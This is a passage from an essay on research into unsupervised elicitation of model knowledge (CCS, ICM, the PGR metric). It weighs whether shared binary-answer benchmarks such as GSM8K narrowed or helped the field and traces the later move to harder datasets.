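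Those designs have a lot in common. CCS, ICM, the agents' methods and most of the 2023 experiments all dealt with questions that have two possible answers. Shrivastava and colleagues later used the same three main datasets as ICM, and Canavan and colleagues altered the ICM study's GSM8K solutions for several of their tests. An unusual feature in those solutions could affect all three studies.

The methods also tend to rely on knowing which items contradict each other, and ICM's datasets include this information. The contradictions are especially easy to identify in the GSM8K test set, which has one right and one wrong solution for each problem.

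A method that needs this structure may do well on these benchmarks but be hard to apply elsewhere. For example, researchers checking whether a single script is malicious may have no rival answer to compare. They can still create a contrast pair by adding "Yes" and "No", but ICM would have fewer ways to rule out giving every script the same label.

Computing limits and convenience reinforce the pattern. ICM's search is practical only when there are few possible answers, because it keeps recalculating how well the labels predict one another. Qiu and colleagues' version can work with free text, but its outputs are harder to compare with gold labels because an open question can have many good answers.

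Even so, the score probably didn't cause most of this narrowing. CCS was already limited to two answers in 2022, a year before PGR, because it needs contrast pairs. The study that introduced PGR included chess, where the model must produce a move. Its recommendations for future work included complicated tasks with free-form answers, and people with third-grade knowledge as supervisors. Later researchers could have followed those suggestions and still used PGR.

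Tasks with two answers are also less restrictive than they look, because a model that can judge which of two responses is better can serve as a reward model for training an assistant to write freely. In 2025, Wen and colleagues gave this as a reason for focusing on such tasks, and then trained a Claude assistant this way. *Coherence Maximization* similarly used ICM on political questions to select existing answers that represented a group, and a chat model used them as examples when writing its own answers.

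The shared score also made weak claims easier to find. Shrivastava and colleagues used the same datasets, floor and ceiling as the ICM paper, so they could show that random labels recovered much of ICM's gain. If every paper had used its own tasks, readers might have taken ICM's near match with gold labels as evidence that its search worked.

That result led quite directly to harder tests. In January 2026, Shrivastava and colleagues called for more difficult datasets and said they were preparing some. Canavan and colleagues, whose team had many of the same members, published them the following month. The second team also tested combinations of unsupervised training and easy labels, built as probes to allow direct comparison with CCS and PCA.

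That choice made the comparison fair but left out fine-tuned methods. A wider comparison would have needed more compute and would have mixed the effect of the labels with that of the training method, as happened in ICM's rerun of CCS.

For the work done so far, the case that the shared score helped research is stronger than the case that it narrowed it, because researchers used the score to expose an easy benchmark and then moved on to harder ones. The single-benchmark experiments show that narrowing is a greater concern when a team can try hundreds of methods against one score. In 2023, Burns and colleagues warned that strong benchmark results alone wouldn't give enough reason to trust methods for superhuman models. Canavan and colleagues give a similar warning about their own datasets, since real tasks may have difficulties that nobody has thought to include.
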